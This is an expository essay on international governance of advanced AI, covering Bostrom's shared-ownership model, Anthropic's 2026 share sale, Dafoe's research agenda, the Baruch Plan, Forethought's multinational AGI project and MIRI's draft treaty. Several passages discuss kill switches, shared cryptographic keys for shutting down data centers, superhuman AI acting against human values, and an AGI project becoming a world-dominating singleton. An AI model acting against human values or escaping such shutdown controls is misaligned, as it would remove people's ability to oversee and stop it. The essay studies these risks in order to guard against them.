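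Bostrom suggested in 2017 that developers own stock in each other, and this proposal extends the idea to countries. He also hopes that shareholding would discourage sabotage, and that influential shareholders would oppose nationalization. The model is easier to adopt than a new international body because it resembles the present system. Bostrom says that he isn't strongly committed to it and wants people to compare it with the alternatives. The usual alternatives are named after the Manhattan Project, CERN and the satellite consortium Intelsat.

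| Model | Who owns the project | Main attraction | Main drawback, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Investors worldwide | Uses existing companies and property law | The poor can buy little, and the host country collects most of the tax |
| Manhattan Project | One government | Direct state control | Excludes everyone outside that country |
| CERN | Several governments | Fairer between countries | Slow to set up, and secrets are hard to keep |
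| Intelsat | Governments, with votes largely tied to investment and use | Greater legitimacy, with a financial return | Needs a treaty and public money, and leaves out private investors |

None of these models would stop others from building AGI separately. Each would need further measures to do that.

Bostrom supports his claim about fairness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. He puts it at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. If the United States nationalized AGI and every American had an equal stake, it would be 0.96, because 95.8 percent of humanity would have none. The comparison is a useful answer to the assumption that public ownership must be more equal. But the gap is small, and the comparison depends on treating money and influence as if they went together.

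Readers raised objections when Bostrom published the paper online. One had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid contributing to the risk of extinction. This reader complained that the model would reward founders and early investors for increasing that risk. Bostrom replied that society should be wary of confiscating wealth from people who followed the existing rules, though governments could add higher tax rates for enormous gains. Another reader pointed out that insiders could make a superintelligence favor them over other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials misuse their positions too. He sees an advantage in the model's "dual veto", since both the company and the government would have to approve a risky step, whereas a state project would need only the government's approval.

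Another objection is that China's weaker property rights would make promises to investors there hard to believe. Bostrom thinks this makes a Chinese version less likely but not less desirable. He conceded to readers who wanted to halt AGI altogether that the model would not suit that aim, but he considers successful alignment more likely than a shutdown.

### Anthropic as a test case

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public, which partially tested the ownership side of the model. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion, so the offering was roughly 5 percent of the company. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reported that individual investors could get up to 20 percent of the offering, which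 is only about 1 percent of the company. More people may come to own a little through index funds in their retirement plans.

Control is much more concentrated than ownership. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. The founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own about 9 percent of the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule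 the trust.

Bostrom allows founders to have extra votes, though he would prefer both votes and profits to be widely spread. Anthropic's record on continuity is therefore mixed. It relies on familiar company law, but seven people can outvote all the other shareholders. Foreign investors can share in the profits but gain almost none of the influence that Bostrom hoped would reassure rival countries.

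The score on universal benefit is low, because the girl in Azerbaijan gets nothing unless someone buys shares for her or gives her some of the proceeds. Epsilon-magnanimity looks more promising. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, and that Anthropic put about 5 percent of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund. At the offering price, the fund's shares were worth around $70 billion, or less than $10 for each person alive. The fund could grow a great deal if AGI made the company richer, but neither the pledges nor the fund guarantees anyone an income.

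The US government had already shown its power over Anthropic. The company announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed draft papers for the share sale. Eleven days later, an export-control order led it to disable its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns.

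The government can therefore use its half of the dual veto, and do so quickly, so the model does well on speed and decisiveness within one country. The order also supports Bostrom's warning that a host government might restrict foreigners' access to AI even if they owned shares in it. But the order did not take anyone's shares, and investors still valued the company at $1.5 trillion five months later, so they evidently did not expect the government to seize it. The restrictions lasted only 18 days, though, which was a mild test of their confidence.

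The model does worst on conditional stabilization. An American order has no direct force over a Chinese developer, and neither half of the veto would apply to one. Bostrom suggests that in a single-company version, governments could help the chosen company gain a big lead and hold back its rivals. That would make a worldwide halt easier, but it would bring back the problem of an actor strong enough to dominate everyone else.

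One of his proposals for protecting investors might offer a way around this. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and data centers would run only while enough of them kept sending approval. With nine countries and a minimum of four approvals, it would take six of them to shut the data centers down. This could let governments stop a dangerous project without giving any one of them supreme power. It would work only in data centers that had the mechanism installed, and the United States would have to let foreign governments switch off its most valuable machines.

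## Dafoe's research agenda and the case for international control

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn left open how to turn their aims into institutions. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) sets out the research needed to do so, and defines the field as the study of how humanity can best manage the transition to advanced AI. The field covers the institutions in which people build and use AI, while AI safety covers how they build it. Dafoe describes four kinds of international body, from weak to strong, and six conditions that would make states more likely to cooperate, but he doesn't settle how much central control the world needs.

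### Security and autonomy

Dafoe asks readers to imagine that a leading lab expects to reach superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion and AI research within 6 to 24 months. He sorts the questions this raises into three clusters and compares them to parts of city planning. The technical landscape is like the price and strength of steel, which limit what anyone can build. AI politics is like the conflicts between developers, residents and businesses. AI ideal governance, which Dafoe considers the least developed cluster, is like the master plan for what people would build if they could cooperate well enough.

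He also names four sources of catastrophe. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could produce "robust totalitarianism", in which leaders no longer depend on the public. Great powers could start a nuclear war by accident, or deliberately to stop a rival from pulling ahead. Superhuman AI could act against human values. Even without these disasters, competition could erode human values, because people would have to keep sacrificing other aims to hold on to their wealth and power. A strong central authority might make war, misaligned AI and the erosion of values less likely, but it could also make totalitarianism permanent.

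In the agenda, Dafoe refers once to a "candidate world hegemon" and several times to stabilization, but never uses the word "singleton". He describes the underlying problem as a tension between security, which includes AI safety and conditional stabilization, and autonomy, which includes freedom, continuity and national sovereignty. Security may require central control of AI development, or close surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down. Dafoe thinks a cooperating multipolar world might manage this, but that a concentration of power might be needed.

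He then asks which arrangements would provide stabilization while infringing least on other values. This question is easier to work on than whether to have a singleton, because states could share control of a few dangerous activities and remain independent in everything else. Technology might also ease the conflict between stabilization and other values. For example, cryptography could let inspectors search data for evidence of a violation without seeing the rest of it.

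Whether advanced AI requires international control depends partly on the cost of safety. In Dafoe's "easy" case, preventing a catastrophe costs 1 to 10 percent as much as developing the system, and ordinary regulation might be enough. In his "hard" case, prevention costs more than development, and someone might need the power to stop careless developers everywhere.

### Four kinds of international body

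| Body | What it does | Who acts against violators |
|---|---|---|
| Standards agency | Defines what counts as safe | States, if they choose to |
| Inspectorate | Also checks compliance and rules on violations | States, with the body's authorization |
| Enforcer | Also has enough power to compel compliance | The body itself |
| Monopoly | Controls the dangerous technology itself | The body itself |

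Dafoe thinks a standards agency is feasible and almost certainly worth having, since states must agree on the rules before they can agree on who is breaking them. He models the inspectorate on the World Trade Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Either of these would leave the world multipolar. An enforcer that could overrule the United States and China would come close to being a singleton, as would a monopoly if AI became decisive in war. Dafoe asks why great powers would give up that much authority, and how anyone could keep such a body from becoming tyrannical.

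### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed that a United Nations agency control the dangerous parts of atomic energy, an arrangement close to a monopoly. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied what happened to the proposal for lessons about technologies such as AI.

The idea came from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, written by a group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own all the raw materials and run every activity with military uses. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

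Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the American proposal, made its terms tougher. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its atomic resources at the start, while the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan to destroy all atomic weapons within three months and leave each country to punish its own violators. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

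Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking probably would not have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviets like an existential threat, because they could have revealed targets for an attack. The order of the steps was also a problem. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining chips were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

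Neither government wanted a deal badly enough. Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said the Soviets would need 20 years, but they tested their first bomb in August 1949. Groves could win arguments about this because he controlled the secret information that others needed to check his estimate.

Historians disagree about how sincere the American offer was. Gregg Herken attributes some of Baruch's changes to vanity, since Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, while Shane Maddock treats the plan as deliberate propaganda. Historians also disagree about how much the discovery of Soviet spying damaged trust. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Much less is known about Soviet decisions than American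 ones, so any judgment about what Moscow might have accepted is uncertain.

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and some generals wanted to use force before it ended. Even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for his pacifism, called for threatening the Soviet Union with war. But the monopoly never gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage. The country had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, its planners struggled to identify targets, and the public was tired of war. A monopoly on a powerful technology is therefore not always enough to dominate the world.

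Some of the lessons apply well to AI. A frightening technology can make radical proposals respectable, and even officials who care mainly about national power may support such proposals, though their support may not last. Experts can influence policy. Secrecy can distort it, and AI companies that keep their strongest models private have some of the advantage that Groves had.

In other ways AI is a harder case. Private companies lead its development, the economy already depends on it, and governments can't detect a training run as easily as a nuclear test. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate gains little from more bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful, so each side would always have a reason to cheat. No AI disaster has shown everyone the danger as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. On the other hand, Zaidi and Dafoe thought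 in 2021 that today's great powers knew more about each other and had fewer directly opposed interests.

### One project for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a monopoly modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat. Its founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would pay one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

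The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Half the computing power would be outside the United States. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and the project would split its encrypted model weights among the founders. Bostrom's idea of shared cryptographic keys has a similar purpose.

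Dafoe's monopoly would be largely outside the great powers' control, whereas this one would be mostly under American control. Forethought defends the American majority as necessary to get the United States to join. Other founders would have some bargaining power, since they could refuse to supply essential chipmaking equipment. But a Soviet physicist objected in 1946 that any international atomic authority would be "in reality, probably… American", and a Chinese official could fairly say the same about this project.

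Forethought has another reason for wanting several governments involved. In *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the first AGI project could become a world government without anyone planning it. Assuming its AI follows instructions, the project's board would by default have the final say over those instructions. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate the economy, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. It could then choose whether to give power back.

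In Bostrom's terms, this would be a singleton. The argument depends on AI progress being fast, long-lasting and concentrated in one project, and Forethought says only that nobody can rule this out. A private company would be the least likely to end up in this position, because its government could seize it first.

MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that a group of democracies should run the project under temporary rules. They think moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters matters much more than moving from there to eight billion people, since the first step multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million and the second only by 80. This comparison considers only the ratio, but the second step would matter a great deal to the billions of people who would otherwise be left out.

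The American majority also weakens the safeguard. If the US government became authoritarian, its partners could block major decisions but not ordinary ones, and half the machines would be on American soil. The draft treaty calls for permanent rules within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then the project might be so powerful that nobody could make it renegotiate.

Others worry that the project would be slow or would fail to keep its technology secret. Forethought answers the first concern by limiting foreign influence and letting the United States run the project day to day, which reduces the protection the partners were meant to provide. A reader of MacAskill and Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) doubted that a project with many governments could stop the technology from spreading. Splitting the weights would make them harder to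 steal but would not stop staff from taking ideas home.

The project might also speed up AI development, because it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill, who favors the project only tentatively, accepts this in exchange for a lead large enough to allow pauses.

### A treaty to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants to prevent superintelligence from arriving before anyone can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), drafts a treaty that the United States and China would sign first. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), countries would have to report any training run above 10²² operations and could not allow runs above 10²⁴. Training GPT-4 took more than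 10²⁵, so the treaty would ban training new models with even a tenth as many operations. Forethought's project would require approval only above 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's limit.

Countries would also have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored site. In 2025 such a cluster cost about $500,000. The 16-chip limit is low because small clusters can do large jobs if they run for long enough. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would reach the threshold for reporting in about 18 days and the threshold for the ban in about five years.

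MIRI's treaty would create an inspectorate whose technical body could pause a training run, its only enforcement power. States would handle all other enforcement through sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by unanimous agreement. Each country could therefore block a ruling against itself, the problem Baruch wanted to solve by abolishing the veto. His critics replied that a veto means little once a treaty has broken down, because other countries can act anyway. The same would be true of MIRI's treaty, and the ultimate penalty for a great power would still be the threat of war.

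That threat raises the most serious objection to the treaty. MIRI replies that frightened states might attack even without a treaty, and that this one would require them to explain themselves publicly, limit the damage and, except in emergencies, try other measures first. These requirements could restrain countries already considering an attack. But the treaty could also make strikes seem more legitimate, and a mistaken strike on a nuclear power could cause the catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent.

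Another objection is that countries could cheat. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is difficult to verify compliance, and especially to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Inspectors can count chips, but better methods let developers do more with fewer, as Moonshot has shown. MIRI would therefore let the technical body change the thresholds and would restrict research into more efficient training. This would strengthen security but considerably reduce autonomy, because officials would have to decide which ideas scientists could pursue or share.

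MIRI also accepts that governments lack the political will today, but points out that this can change suddenly after a crisis. The history of 1946 only partly supports this. Hiroshima made international control official American policy within months, but support faded almost as quickly.

### Would states agree?

Dafoe's six conditions help show what has changed since 2018. The judgments for 2026 below are based on the proposals above and the state of competition between AI developers.

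| Condition for cooperation | Dafoe's view in 2018 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides see a strong interest in agreeing | Possible, if they come to fear an unrestricted race | More public concern, but no joint commitment to limits |
| They trust each other | Fairly good for an arms race | Probably worse |
| They agree on what a deal should contain | Poor | Detailed drafts exist, but they conflict |
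| Anyone can check compliance quickly | Poor, though technology might help | Plausible for large clusters, poor for research |
| Cheating by one side would do the other little harm | Poor, though technology might help | Worse, because rivals are only months apart |
| Neither side gains much by cheating | Poor | Worse, because AI is worth much more |

Trust between China and the West may have changed the most. In 2018 Dafoe could describe their relations as relatively cooperative, but the United States now restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips even in other countries. Those restrictions might give Washington something to trade in a negotiation, but they also give Beijing reason to suspect that any limit on computing power is meant to keep China behind.

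The conditions also affect each other. Moving chips into a few monitored sites would make cheating easier to detect and delay its benefits, so better verification could partly make up for a lack of trust. But the two governments would need some trust to begin, because each would have to reveal where its chips are. The Baruch Plan failed partly over that kind of disclosure.

The agreements states have made are much weaker than any of Dafoe's four bodies. In 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from advanced AI but set no binding limits. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which covers one dangerous use of AI but does not limit its development.

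The Paris Call of November 2026 is more specific, but the most important governments did not sign it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signers promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak.

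The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) says that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. It calls for cooperation but creates no common authority, so it falls short even of a standards agency. The British government wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (Libnanews, 2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it would be a better test of whether a standards agency is possible.

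MIRI suggests a step between such declarations and a treaty, in which the United States and China would notify each other before major training runs. Neither would have to stop building AI or admit foreign inspectors. Each could check the other's notices against its own intelligence to find out whether the other was honest before either had to rely on the other's honesty.
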